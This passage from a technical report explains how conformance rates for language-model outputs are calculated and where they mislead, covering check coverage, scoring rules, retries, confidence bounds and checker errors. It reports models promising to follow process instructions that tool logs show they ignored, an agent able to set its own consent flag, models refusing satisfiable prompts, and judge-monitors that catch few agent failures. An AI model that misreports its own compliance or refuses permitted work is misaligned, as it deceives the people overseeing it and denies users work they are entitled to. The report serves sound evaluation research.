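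The user also chooses whether the system cancels the query, drops the affected row, or continues with the faulty value when an output keeps failing. With the last option, the final data may violate a constraint in the query, so a reader also needs to know the failure setting. Lee and colleagues present a design but report no measurements of how well it works.

### Checks learned from labelled outputs

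Sometimes people can tell good outputs from bad ones but have not written down the rules. AutoPyVerifier, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, describe, starts from a set of outputs already labelled as meeting or missing an objective, such as a correct final answer. A language model writes several small sets of Python checks, and a search procedure improves them. At each step the procedure picks the set S with the highest value of:

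`F1(S) + α × exploration(S) − β × size(S) + γ × feasible(S)`

F1 measures how well the checks reproduce the labels. The exploration term favours sets that the search has rarely tried to improve, and the size term penalises sets with many checks. The feasibility term is 1 if the checks correctly classify more than half of the good outputs and more than half of the bad outputs, and 0 otherwise, so a set that accepts everything gets 0. The weights α, β and γ vary by task.

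A language model then examines examples that the chosen set wrongly accepted or rejected and diagnoses the faults. Another call to the model produces up to three revised sets. After 20 steps, the procedure returns the set with the highest F1, breaking ties in favor of the smaller set.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran the search with five models on outputs from GPT-4.1. The final sets had one to six checks. The largest gain was on a function-calling benchmark, where F1 rose from 30.1 to 85.1 per cent when GPT-5.4 wrote the checks. On IFBench, the final F1 ranged from 39.5 to 81.5 per cent, depending on which model wrote the checks.

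These figures come from the best runs and were measured on outputs that also guided the search, so testing the checks on another model's outputs is fairer. On outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the best IFBench checks still scored 79.5 per cent, but the GPT-5.4 function-calling checks fell to 49.7 per cent, no better than the set the search started from.

Anyone can run a learned check and get the same verdict, but unlike with a written check, a pass shows only that the output resembles those labelled as good. If the labels record correctness, the check predicts correctness and may be wrong even when its code works as intended.

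### Check coverage

However engineers produce their checks, some requirements usually remain without one, so check coverage is rarely complete. As a formula:

`check coverage = written requirements with a check ÷ all written requirements`

Suppose a company has 20 written requirements and has built checks for 12 of them. Its check coverage is 12 ÷ 20, or 60 per cent. If an output passes all 12 checks, its conformance rate over those checks is 100 per cent, but nobody has tested the other eight. Assuming the checks are accurate, the output satisfies between 12 and 20 requirements, or 60 to 100 per cent. If it had passed only 10 of the 12 checks, the range would be 50 to 90 per cent.

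Zhang and colleagues encoded 31 of the 53 railway regulations (58 per cent), which took a research scientist three days. A scenario that breaks one of the other 22 could still pass every encoded rule.

Coverage also depends on what counts as one requirement. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. Code can therefore check one of two requirements if the firm counts each condition separately, but none if it counts the whole rule as one.

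Rhodes's data show a similar difference. A language model labelled 153 of 231 separate conditions (66 per cent) as ones that a fixed procedure could settle. The conditions came from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, the US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. A person gave the same label to only 20 of 53 whole FINRA rules (38 per cent). Because the labellers differed, the way of counting may not explain the whole gap. Both figures are upper limits on coverage, since they count checks that someone could write, whether or not anyone has.

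### Conditional rules

A rule of the form "if X, then Y" is satisfied whenever X is false. Sigloch and Benzmüller use such a rule in their system for damage reports. If the input contains a safety-critical term, it must also state how the device failed and its regulatory risk category. In logical form:

`NOT critical_term OR (failure_mode AND risk_category)`

An input with no critical term passes because the left side is true, whatever else it contains. This is correct, but it can inflate a conformance rate. Suppose a company requires any invoice output that lists a discount to name who approved it. Out of 100 outputs, 95 list no discount and pass automatically. Of the other five, three name the approver. The conformance rate is 98 per cent, but only 60 per cent of the outputs to which the rule applied followed it. Reporting "not applicable" as a separate result would show the difference.

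If the program looks for the condition in the model's output, the rule won't apply when the model omits the discount. Looking in the original invoice prevents this. Sigloch and Benzmüller's system searches the input for critical terms before the language model writes anything, so the model cannot stop the rule from applying. A search for fixed terms can still miss a hazard that the input describes in other words.

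Sometimes the program cannot determine whether the condition holds. ESL's "unknown" value distinguishes this case from a condition that is false. If a company treats the two the same, missing information will look like compliance.

### Instructions about the process

The text of an answer may not reveal whether a model followed an instruction about how to work. Shin's compliance gap is the share of sessions in which a model says it will follow such an instruction minus the share in which the tool-call log shows that it did. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions to read files individually but never did, a gap of 100 percentage points. None of the six models in the main experiment complied in any session under the default wording.

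Compliance depended heavily on the task and the available tools. When told to, models kept an audit trail 97 per cent of the time but masked personal data only 4 per cent of the time. Removing the tools that let a model delegate or batch its work raised compliance with the file-reading instruction from zero to about 75 per cent. The main experiment used older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, so these rates may not apply to current systems.

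Shin also asked nine people to judge compliance from the text alone, and they correctly identified none of the 15 compliant sessions. Shin argues that no reader could judge this reliably, citing a theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its origin. The theorem limits readers to the evidence in the text, but it does not prove that the text contains none. For example, a summary that mentions an error planted deep in one file is some evidence that the model opened the file. Language models given the auditing task did better than the nine people, recovering 40 per cent of cases.

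A log is much stronger evidence because the software that runs the tools writes it, not the model. It still covers only part of what the auditor wanted. Fifty Read calls show that the assistant opened fifty files, but not that it considered their contents.

### Principles

Some requirements are broad standards that nobody can reduce to a list of conditions. The UK Financial Conduct Authority, for example, requires financial promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading". A firm could write a check for each required disclaimer. But Sarkar (2026) points out in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* that a promotion can contain every disclaimer and still mislead as a whole. For instance, the risk warning might follow three paragraphs about guaranteed wealth.

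Sarkar used 168 invented scenarios about cryptoasset promotions to test automated assessments of this principle and of another, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. On ordinary texts, a language-model judge was right 96 per cent of the time about "fair, clear and not misleading" and 74 per cent of the time about good outcomes. Sarkar then added reassuring statements, such as that the client could afford a total loss, to promotions that broke the good-outcomes principle. The judge's accuracy fell to 27 per cent on that principle but only to 92 per cent on "fair, clear and not misleading", where a keyword checker got every altered text wrong.

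The altered set had only 28 texts across both principles, and Sarkar alone set the labels, so the percentages are rough. They still illustrate the risk of replacing a principle with a list of phrases, since a writer can add the phrases without making the promotion fairer. A firm can check that the disclaimers are present, but it should report the result as conformance to a disclaimer rule, because the principle itself remains outside its check coverage.

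### Can models tell which requirements are checkable?

NSVIF uses a language model to decide which constraints code can check. Rhodes tested whether models can make that decision reliably. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) labelled 832 conditions from six collections by whether a fixed procedure could settle each one from stated facts or whether it needed judgement.

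Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases, including IFEval's instructions, but between 0.20 and 0.50 on the 231 conditions from regulatory texts. GPT-4o classified 41 of those conditions as checkable, while Llama classified 145 that way.

Sending a checkable condition to a judge wastes money, but the expense is visible. Using code to check a condition that needs judgement is more dangerous, because the system then certifies compliance that nobody has assessed. All four models tended towards this second mistake on 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent. They classified between 29 and 71 per cent of the judgement conditions as checkable, and GPT-4o had the highest rate, although it was the most cautious model on regulatory text.

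Rhodes suggests that these rules look mechanical because they name data fields. One such rule forbids the agent from setting `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. A program can read that field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would show only that the agent claimed to have consent.

More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did not make them reliable. When given a decision procedure and worked examples, the models assigned the same label to 71 regulatory conditions that they had previously labelled differently. That label was correct for only 57.7 per cent of these conditions, whereas labelling all 71 checkable would have been correct for 74.6 per cent.

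Accepting a condition as checkable only when all four models agreed worked better on regulatory text. Of the 33 conditions accepted this way, 97 per cent were labelled checkable, but they were only about a fifth of all the checkable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, the models shared the same bias, and the share of accepted conditions labelled checkable fell to 83 per cent.

Rhodes therefore tried testing the checks themselves. A model writes a check for the condition, and the procedure accepts it only if it passes three main tests. The check must read fields that the agent cannot write, its result must change when those fields change, and its result must stay the same when the record is reworded. On the credit agent's rules, this procedure accepted 20 conditions, of which 17 were truly checkable. Unanimous agreement had accepted 41, of which 34 were checkable. The new procedure made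 three dangerous mistakes instead of seven, but found only half as many checkable conditions. It also cannot determine whether a check covers the whole requirement. For example, one of the agent's rules contained three obligations, and the generated check tested only one.

The correct labels for the regulatory conditions came from a language model, which could share the biases under test. To address this, Rhodes had one person label 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Agreement between models was again low, with kappa between 0.34 and 0.48, but this time every model erred towards labelling rules as uncheckable, missing between 45 and 85 per cent of the checkable ones. The direction of the error therefore depends on the material. A small model trained to reason at length labelled 92 per cent of the credit agent's judgement conditions as checkable. Rhodes did not test a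 frontier reasoning model.

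## How conformance rates are calculated

A conformance rate is a fraction that depends on what evaluators count, which cases they include in the denominator, and how much credit they give an output that passes only some checks. In the following example, these choices change the rate from 43 to 94 per cent.

Suppose the company sends four invoices to a model and runs four checks on each output. The output must conform to the schema, its total must equal the sum of the lines, its issue date must not be in the future, and its currency must match the supplier's record. If an output fails a check, the model can retry up to twice. Invoices 1 and 2 pass on the first attempt. Invoice 3 has a future date on the first attempt and passes on the second. All three attempts at invoice 4 fail only the sum check. The log therefore contains seven attempts, which give five different rates.

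| What the company counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that pass every check | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| First attempts that pass every check | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Final outputs that pass every check | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Fields in the final outputs without a violation | 22 of 24 | 92% |
| Checks that the final outputs pass | 15 of 16 | 94% |

The field rate assumes that each output contains all six fields of the schema. It counts the incorrect sum as a failure in both `lines` and `total`, because the check doesn't identify which is wrong. Counting only `total` as a failure would give 23 of 24 fields, or 96 per cent.

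The attempt rate affects the company's bill, since the company pays for every attempt, and the rate for final outputs shows how many invoices a clerk will have to enter by hand.

Another source of disagreement is how to count checks that could not run. If the last output for invoice 4 had not parsed, the program could not have tested the sum, the date or the currency. Counting those three checks as failures gives 12 of 16, or 75 per cent, while leaving them out gives 12 of 13, or 92 per cent. Leaving them out favours unreadable outputs, because an output that doesn't parse then counts as one failure, while one that parses but breaks two rules counts as two.

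### Three ways to combine rules

Suppose there are n outputs and m rules, and s(i, j) is 1 if output i passes rule j and 0 if it fails. Each rule also has a weight w(j) for how serious a violation would be. The three usual scores are:

```
all-rules-pass rate    = Σi [ s(i,1) × s(i,2) × ... × s(i,m) ] / n

mean per-rule rate     = Σi Σj s(i,j) / (n × m)

severity-weighted rate = Σi Σj [ w(j) × s(i,j) ] / (n × Σj w(j))
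```

The all-rules-pass rate uses the product of an output's rule scores. A single 0 makes that product 0, so an output with one violation scores the same as an output with four. The mean per-rule rate gives partial credit. For the final outputs above, the all-rules-pass rate is 75 per cent and the mean per-rule rate is 94 per cent.

For the severity-weighted rate, suppose the company gives the schema and the sum rule a weight of 5 each, and the date and currency rules a weight of 1 each. The four outputs then score 43 of 48 possible points, or 90 per cent. If invoice 4 had broken the date rule instead of the sum rule, the total would have been 47 points, or 98 per cent, while the mean per-rule rate would still be 94 per cent. The weights are a judgement, however, and with a weight of 20 for the sum rule, the original outputs would score 81 per cent. A severity-weighted rate therefore means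 little unless its weights are published with it.

Even with weights, an output can make up for a serious violation by passing easy checks. Some evaluations prevent this with a gate. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a test in which an answer in the wrong language scores zero, however many explicit instructions it follows.

The mean conformance rate can be calculated in two ways, which can give different results when outputs have different numbers of rules. Suppose one output passes its only rule and another passes one of three. Pooling the rules gives 2 passes out of 4, or 50 per cent. Averaging the two outputs' rates, 100 and 33 per cent, gives 67 per cent.

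### Strict and loose scoring

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, defined four rates for IFEval, whose 541 prompts each contain one or more checkable instructions. Two of the rates differ in the unit they count:

```
prompt-level accuracy      = prompts with every instruction followed / all prompts

instruction-level accuracy = instructions followed / all instructions
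```

Prompt-level accuracy is an all-rules-pass rate, and instruction-level accuracy is a pooled per-rule rate. Each has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks edited copies and accepts the instruction if any copy passes. For a response r and an instruction i:

```
strict(r, i) = check(r, i)

loose(r, i)  = 1 if check(t(r), i) = 1 for at least one edit t
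               0 otherwise
```

The three basic edits are removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, removing the first line, and removing the last line. The program tries every combination of these edits, including none, which makes eight versions. Because the unedited response is one of them, the loose score can never be lower than the strict score.

Zhou and colleagues added loose scoring because exact checks rejected some acceptable responses. For example, an email that had to end with a particular postscript failed if the model put the postscript in bold. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of correct JSON after the words "Sure, here is the answer:", which fails strict scoring and passes loose scoring. Output A, the invoice in a code fence, would also pass loose scoring, because removing the first and last lines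 removes the fence.

Loose scoring also accepts some responses that break the instruction. If a payment reminder has 55 words and a limit of 50, removing a first line of five or more words makes it pass. Zhou and colleagues warn about this and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. Their formula also allows each instruction to be checked against a different edited copy of the response. If a prompt asks for a title on the first line and at most 50 words, a response can pass the title check with its first line kept and the length check with that line removed, even if no single version satisfies both.

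The four rates for the two models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 were:

| Model | Prompt-level strict | Prompt-level loose | Instruction-level strict | Instruction-level loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 47.0% | 55.8% | 59.1% |

Here the unit of counting affects the conformance rate more than the strictness of the check does. Counting by instruction instead of by prompt raises the rate by 6 to 13 percentage points, while using the loose check instead of the strict one raises it by 2 to 4.

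Later reports don't always give all four scores. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives only their average. For GPT-4, that average would be 81.3 per cent, which isn't the share of prompts or of instructions that the model followed. *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of conflicting instructions, averages strict and loose scores. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for steering models, uses prompt-level strict accuracy for its main comparison. With ordinary prompting, its five models scored between 61.7 and 83.4 per cent. A reader who sees "81 per cent on IFEval" needs to know which calculation produced it.

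### Schemas missing from the denominator

A system can also raise its rate by refusing difficult cases. Three kinds of coverage that Geng and colleagues defined for JSONSchemaBench help to reveal this. They apply to engines, the programs that enforce a schema while a model writes:

- Declared coverage is the share of schemas that the engine processes without rejecting them or crashing.
- Empirical coverage is the share of schemas for which the experiment produced a conforming output.
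- True coverage is the share of schemas that the engine enforces exactly, allowing every conforming output and no others.

Nobody can measure true coverage by sampling, because most schemas allow infinitely many outputs. The compliance rate uses the two that can be measured:

`compliance rate = empirical coverage ÷ declared coverage`

The table shows the results for GitHub Hard, a set of 1,240 large schemas from public code repositories. "Model only" means no engine constrained the output.

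| System | Declared coverage | Empirical coverage | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| XGrammar | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Llamacpp | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Guidance | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Outlines | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| OpenAI | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

OpenAI has the best compliance rate and Guidance the best empirical coverage. OpenAI's service accepted about 110 of the 1,240 schemas and produced a conforming output for practically all of them. Guidance produced conforming outputs for about 500 schemas but failed on nearly a third of those it accepted. The compliance rate matters more to a company that can simplify its schemas until the service accepts them, while empirical coverage matters more if a customer or regulator dictates the schemas. When a service refuses a schema, the user at least finds out before the model writes anything.

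The comparison isn't entirely fair, since OpenAI's service used its own model and the open-source engines used the very small Llama 3.2 1B. Empirical coverage also depends on the time limit. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds to prepare each schema and 40 seconds to generate one output, and attribute Outlines's low compliance mainly to timeouts. One conforming output per schema is also weak evidence that an engine enforces the schema, because the model might have produced the same output without constraints.

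These results date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since. *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes a redesigned engine that prepares most of the benchmark's schemas within a millisecond. *GRID* (2026), which presents a rival engine, tested a sample of 315 schemas. Guidance's engine, llguidance, rejected 62 of them, so its declared coverage was 80 per cent. XGrammar rejected none, but it made 37 errors by accepting invalid data and 27 by blocking valid data.

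*DConstrain* (2026) provides more evidence that an engine can accept a schema without enforcing it. The paper's own engine, built for models that fill in many tokens at once, could handle 81.4 per cent of 5,754 schemas from the benchmark. The paper also tested XGrammar on 305 of the schemas that this engine rejected. XGrammar accepted 298, but for at least 124 of them, a limited search found invalid JSON that it would allow. One schema required a value to match exactly one of several types, including integer and number. The value 0 is invalid because it matches both, yet XGrammar allowed it. These 305 schemas were unusually difficult, so the result is weak evidence of XGrammar's error rate on ordinary ones.

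None of these newer runs repeats the 2025 experiment on the same schemas, so their results can't be used to update the table above. Comparing engines only on schemas they all accept would give their rates a common denominator. Geng and colleagues did this when they measured speed, but the shared schemas tend to be easier.

Other researchers also remove cases before scoring:

- *STAGE* (2026), a study of turning source text into JSON, scored its untrained model on the 798 of 851 schemas that XGrammar could handle, and its trained model on all 851. Even a perfect score on the 798 would cover only 93.8 per cent of the full set.
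- *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) started with 100 schemas and dropped 30 that its method could not express or that needed too much computation.
- *DIAL* used 219 of IFBench's 300 prompts, partly to exclude instructions too similar to those in its training data.

The last reason for excluding cases makes the test fairer, but the other two studies exclude cases the method can't handle. Readers can calculate the rate over the full set if a study reports the original number of cases and the reason for each exclusion.

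### Ten rules at 95 per cent each

High rates for individual rules can hide a low rate for whole outputs. Suppose an output must satisfy ten rules and passes each one 95 per cent of the time. If the results are independent, meaning that passing one rule doesn't change the chance of passing another, the chance of passing all ten is:

`0.95^10 = 0.599`

If there are ten independent rules and each has a pass rate of 95 per cent, about 40 per cent of outputs would break at least one rule. For 95 per cent of outputs to pass all ten, each rule would need a pass rate of about 99.5 per cent.

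When 95 per cent of outputs satisfy each of ten rules, the share that satisfy all ten can be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent if failures are not independent. It is 95 per cent if the same outputs break every rule, and 50 per cent if no output breaks more than one, because a different 5 per cent of outputs then breaks each rule. The mean per-rule rate is 95 per cent in every case, so it can't be used to work out how many outputs satisfy all the rules.

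In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured how the two rates diverge as constraints accumulate. The study gave 15 models 4,527 prompts with 1 to 12 constraints each, drawn from 36 types, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. Code performed all 369,753 constraint checks. Another program screened out combinations that no text could satisfy, except for 444 prompts that Vasileva deliberately made impossible and analysed separately.

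With one constraint, the models succeeded 70.7 per cent of the time on average. With eight, they satisfied 40.7 per cent of the individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7 per cent of responses. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, met every constraint in fewer than half of its responses once it was given seven. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six constraints, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve models at three or fewer.

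The per-constraint rate itself also fell as prompts became longer lists of demands. For k constraints, Vasileva fitted the formula:

`mean per-constraint rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)`

Each added constraint therefore reduced the average rate by about 8 per cent of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and its predictions for prompts with nine to twelve were off by 0.2 percentage points on average. The constraints in longer prompts were not harder when tested alone, so their difficulty doesn't explain the decline.

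Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent and that whole-response success drops sharply because the individual rates multiply. The average correlation between failures on two constraints was only 0.067, where 0 means no association. But multiplying the average rate across eight constraints gives 0.407^8, or about 0.08 per cent, far below the observed 5.7 per cent. One reason is that the average mixes strong and weak models. If one model passes each constraint 90 per cent of the time and another never does, their average is 45 per cent, and 0.45^8 is 0.2 per cent. But the first model would pass all eight constraints 43 per cent of the time, so the pair's average whole-response rate would be about 22 per cent.

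A refusal also breaks most constraints at once, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the possible prompts they failed. The correlation of 0.067 may understate how strongly constraints fail together, because Vasileva took the median across models for each pair of constraints. The multiplication therefore explains well why whole-response rates are so much lower, but it is a poor way to calculate them from an average.

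The exact thresholds depend on the test settings too. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. Vasileva describes twelve constraints as a stress test and estimates that real systems usually combine two to six.

### What retries do to the rate

Many systems check an output and ask the model to try again if it fails. If each attempt passes with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the first attempt and r retries passes is:

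`1 − (1 − p)^(r + 1)`

With a first-attempt rate of 70 per cent and three retries, the conformance rate after retries is 1 − 0.3^4, or 99.2 per cent. This assumes that an invoice that has just failed is as likely to pass on the next attempt as any other. But some invoices are harder, and these are retried more often. The table compares three situations with the same first-attempt rate.

| How the invoices vary | First attempts that pass | All attempts that pass | Invoices that pass within four attempts |
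|---|---|---|---|
| Every invoice has a 70% chance on each attempt | 70% | 70% | 99% |
| Half always pass; half have a 40% chance on each attempt | 70% | 59% | 94% |
| 70% always pass; 30% never do | 70% | 37% | 70% |

In the last row, the 70 easy invoices take one attempt each and the 30 impossible ones take four each, so 70 of 190 attempts pass. The rate over all attempts falls because the impossible invoices account for more of the attempts, even though the model is no worse at reading any invoice.

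Vasileva found that retrying helps much less than it would if attempts were independent. Three models each wrote five responses to every prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if any response satisfied every constraint. The largest gains were 22 to 24 percentage points, while independent attempts would have produced gains of 51 to 54. The five responses were nearly always different texts, but they kept breaking the same constraints.

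Showing a model its error message can raise the pass rate on the next attempt. In Verma's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed every first attempt, but about half of its second attempts (240 of 475) passed after it had seen the error. Across all the models Verma tested, 71.8 per cent of all attempts and 75.7 per cent of first attempts passed, and 97.4 per cent of runs eventually completed all three stages.

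The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends reporting both valid@1 and valid@k. In the usual notation, valid@1 is the pass rate for a single attempt, and valid@k is the share of tasks in which at least one of k attempts passes. Reporting the average number of attempts as well would show how much retrying the higher rate required.

### Passing every time

Some uses require every run to conform. A company that runs a monthly report through a model, for example, needs all twelve of the year's outputs to conform. The measure for such uses is the share of tasks in which all k runs pass. If each run of a task passes independently with probability p, the probability that all k runs pass is p^k. A task with a 95 per cent chance of passing each run has only a 54 per cent chance of passing twelve in a row.

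A model's average pass rate doesn't show how consistently it passes the same task on repeated runs. Suppose two models each average 90 per cent. If the first has an independent 90 per cent chance of passing any task on each run, its chance of passing a given task eight times in a row is 43 per cent. If the second always passes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, it passes 90 per cent of tasks on all eight runs. Engineers can find and work around the second model's failures because they always occur on the same tasks, whereas the first model can fail on any task.

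Telling them apart requires running each task several times. If a task passes c of n runs, the estimated chance that k runs all pass is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

`C(c, k) / C(n, k)`

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For a task that passes 9 of 10 runs, the estimate for k = 5 is 126 ÷ 252, or 50 per cent, because half of all groups of five runs include the failed one. The company then averages these estimates over its tasks. The coverage table for JSONSchemaBench can't provide such a figure because Geng and colleagues generated only one output per schema.

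### How certain is a rate near 100 per cent?

Suppose 300 outputs all pass. The observed rate is 100 per cent, but a model that fails once in a thousand outputs would usually produce the same result. The textbook 95 per cent confidence interval for an observed rate p over n outputs is:

`p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)`

When p is 1, the second term is 0, so the interval runs from 100 to 100 per cent. This would imply certainty whether there were 300 trials or only three.

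A better method is to find the highest failure rate f that could plausibly produce no failures. The chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − f)^300. Setting this to 5 per cent gives f = 0.00994, so the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of outputs gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. To support a claim of 99.9 per cent conformance, the company would need about 3,000 outputs without a failure.

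The textbook formula also works badly when there are only a few failures. For 299 passes out of 300, it gives an interval from 99.0 to 100.3 per cent, although a rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. The Wilson interval, which stays within the possible range, runs from 98.1 to 99.9 per cent. Its lower end is almost a percentage point lower, which matters if a contract requires 99 per cent.

All these calculations assume independent outputs. Suppose the 300 outputs came from 30 invoices with ten runs each. If each invoice either always passes or always fails, the extra runs add no information, and the company has really tested 30 cases. The upper bound on the share of failing invoices is then about 10 per cent instead of 1. For groups of equal size, a common approximation is:

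`effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)`

Here m is the number of outputs per group and ρ is the correlation between outputs in the same group. With ten runs per invoice and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 outputs provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the bound is about 5 per cent. The same problem arises when a company applies ten rules to each of 300 outputs and counts the results as 3,000 independent trials.

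Verma used a clustered bootstrap to account for grouping. A program drew questions at random from the data, allowing repeats, and kept every run and attempt for each question drawn. It did this 2,000 times, recalculating the rate each time, and the middle 95 per cent of the results formed the interval. This keeps related attempts together, but it can't give a useful interval when every output passes, because every redrawn set also has a rate of 100 per cent. Verma reports no interval in such cases. A company with a perfect record can still use the rule of three, cautiously counting each separate invoice as one trial.

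## Errors made by the checks

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the sample but assumes that every verdict is right. A wrong verdict is either a false accept, which passes an output that breaks the requirement, or a false reject, which fails an output that meets it. Whether a verdict is wrong depends on what counts as the requirement. The pattern that rejected `888_7th_avenue` worked as written, so its verdict was a false reject only if the company really wanted a faithful identifier and the pattern was a poor way to test for one.

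Suppose a company runs a check on 1,000 outputs and 900 pass. If an expert then established the truth about every output, the result might be:

| | Meets the requirement | Breaks the requirement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passes it | 839 | 61 (false accepts) | 900 |
| Check fails it | 8 (false rejects) | 92 | 100 |
| Total | 847 | 153 | 1,000 |

The company normally sees only the right-hand column, so it would report a conformance rate of 90 per cent, although only about 85 per cent of the outputs comply.

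### Correcting the rate

Let r be the share of compliant outputs that the check passes, and f the share of non-compliant outputs that it passes. In the table, r is 839 ÷ 847, or 0.99, and f is 61 ÷ 153, or 0.40. The outputs that pass come from both groups, so if c is the true share of compliant outputs:

`observed rate = r × c + f × (1 − c)`

Solving for c gives the corrected rate:

`c = (observed rate − f) / (r − f)`

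In this example, the result is (0.90 − 0.40) ÷ (0.99 − 0.40), or about 0.85. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language-model judges and traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

The formula works only if r is greater than f, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If the two are equal, compliant and non-compliant outputs pass equally often, so a pass gives no information about compliance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable if they are close. With r at 0.60 and f at 0.50, for example, a change of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by ten points.

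False rejects matter more as outputs improve. If 990 of the 1,000 outputs complied, the same check would wrongly reject about 10 of those 990 and correctly reject 6 of the other 10, so most of its rejections would be mistakes.

### Estimating r and f by hand

To estimate r and f, people label a sample of outputs without seeing the check's verdicts, and the company compares the labels with the verdicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of the 70 pairs labelled similar and 91 of the 94 labelled dissimilar, so r is 0.87 and f is 0.03.

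Such estimates are uncertain. Suppose the labelled sample contains 50 non-compliant outputs and the check passed 20 of them. The estimate of f is 0.40, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.54, which puts true compliance between 80 and 87 per cent. Sampling error in the observed rate, taken alone, moves the corrected rate by about three points either way. Finding 50 non-compliant outputs would mean labelling about 330 outputs at random, because only 15 per cent are non-compliant.

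Labelling equal numbers of passes and failures biases the estimate of f unless each group is weighted by its real size. In this example, a sample of 100 passes and 100 failures would contain 7 non-compliant passes and 8 compliant failures. Without weighting, f comes to 7 ÷ 99, or 0.07, which is too low because failures make up half the sample but only 10 per cent of the outputs. The formula then raises the rate from 90 to 98 per cent when it should lower it. With weighting, the compliance rate is 93 per cent of the 90 per cent that passed plus 8 per cent of the 10 per cent that failed, or about 85 per cent.

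The study of reviewers resampled both its papers and its labelled results 10,000 times and applied the formula each time, so that the final interval would include the extra uncertainty. It also had to assume that the error rates from the labelled pairs held for all 65,704 pairs, although no labelled pair had two human reviewers.

That assumption often fails. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checks used in training. In one study, the share of wrong answers a checker rejected fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the model writing the answers became stronger, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The same checker rejected 49 per cent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and under 1 per cent of correct answers to the easiest quarter. A company that measures r and f on one model's outputs should therefore measure them again when it changes the model.

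If r is 1 and every output passes, the formula returns 100 per cent whatever the value of f. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language-model judges that monitor transaction agents, put the judge's recall at about 0.2 of the failure patterns, and in one batch the judge reported no failures at all. Without human labels, a reader cannot tell whether such a batch is free of failures. With labels, the rule of three can still give an upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 passes, that bound is 1 per cent if the check is perfect, but 5 per cent if the check catches only one violation in five.

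### Brittle text matching

Checks that compare text often reject a right answer in an unexpected form. In one maths problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the reference answer was 448/15625. The model wrote 0.028672, which is the same number, and an exact-match checker rejected it. The study counted the errors of a rule-based checker and a language-model judge on 500 problems:

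| | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| False rejects | 52 | 81 |
| False accepts | 0 | 168 |
| Wrong verdicts | 10.4% | 49.8% |
| Error in the measured pass rate | 10.4 points too low | 17.4 points too high |

The judge was wrong about half the time, but its false accepts and false rejects partly cancelled out, so its pass rate looks more accurate than its individual verdicts were. One of the false accepts was a response with an empty answer box. These error figures are shares of all 500 problems, not r and f, which can't be calculated without the number of correct answers.

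Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern in rule-based maths checkers. The answers these checkers accept are right at least 99 per cent of the time, but the checkers reject on average 7 to 14 per cent of correct answers, and 42 to 65 per cent on general science questions. Acceptance rates also depend on settings. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Checkers can also accept wrong answers. One that Gupta and Joshi describe accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, so it would accept a total of 12,001 for an invoice of 12,000.

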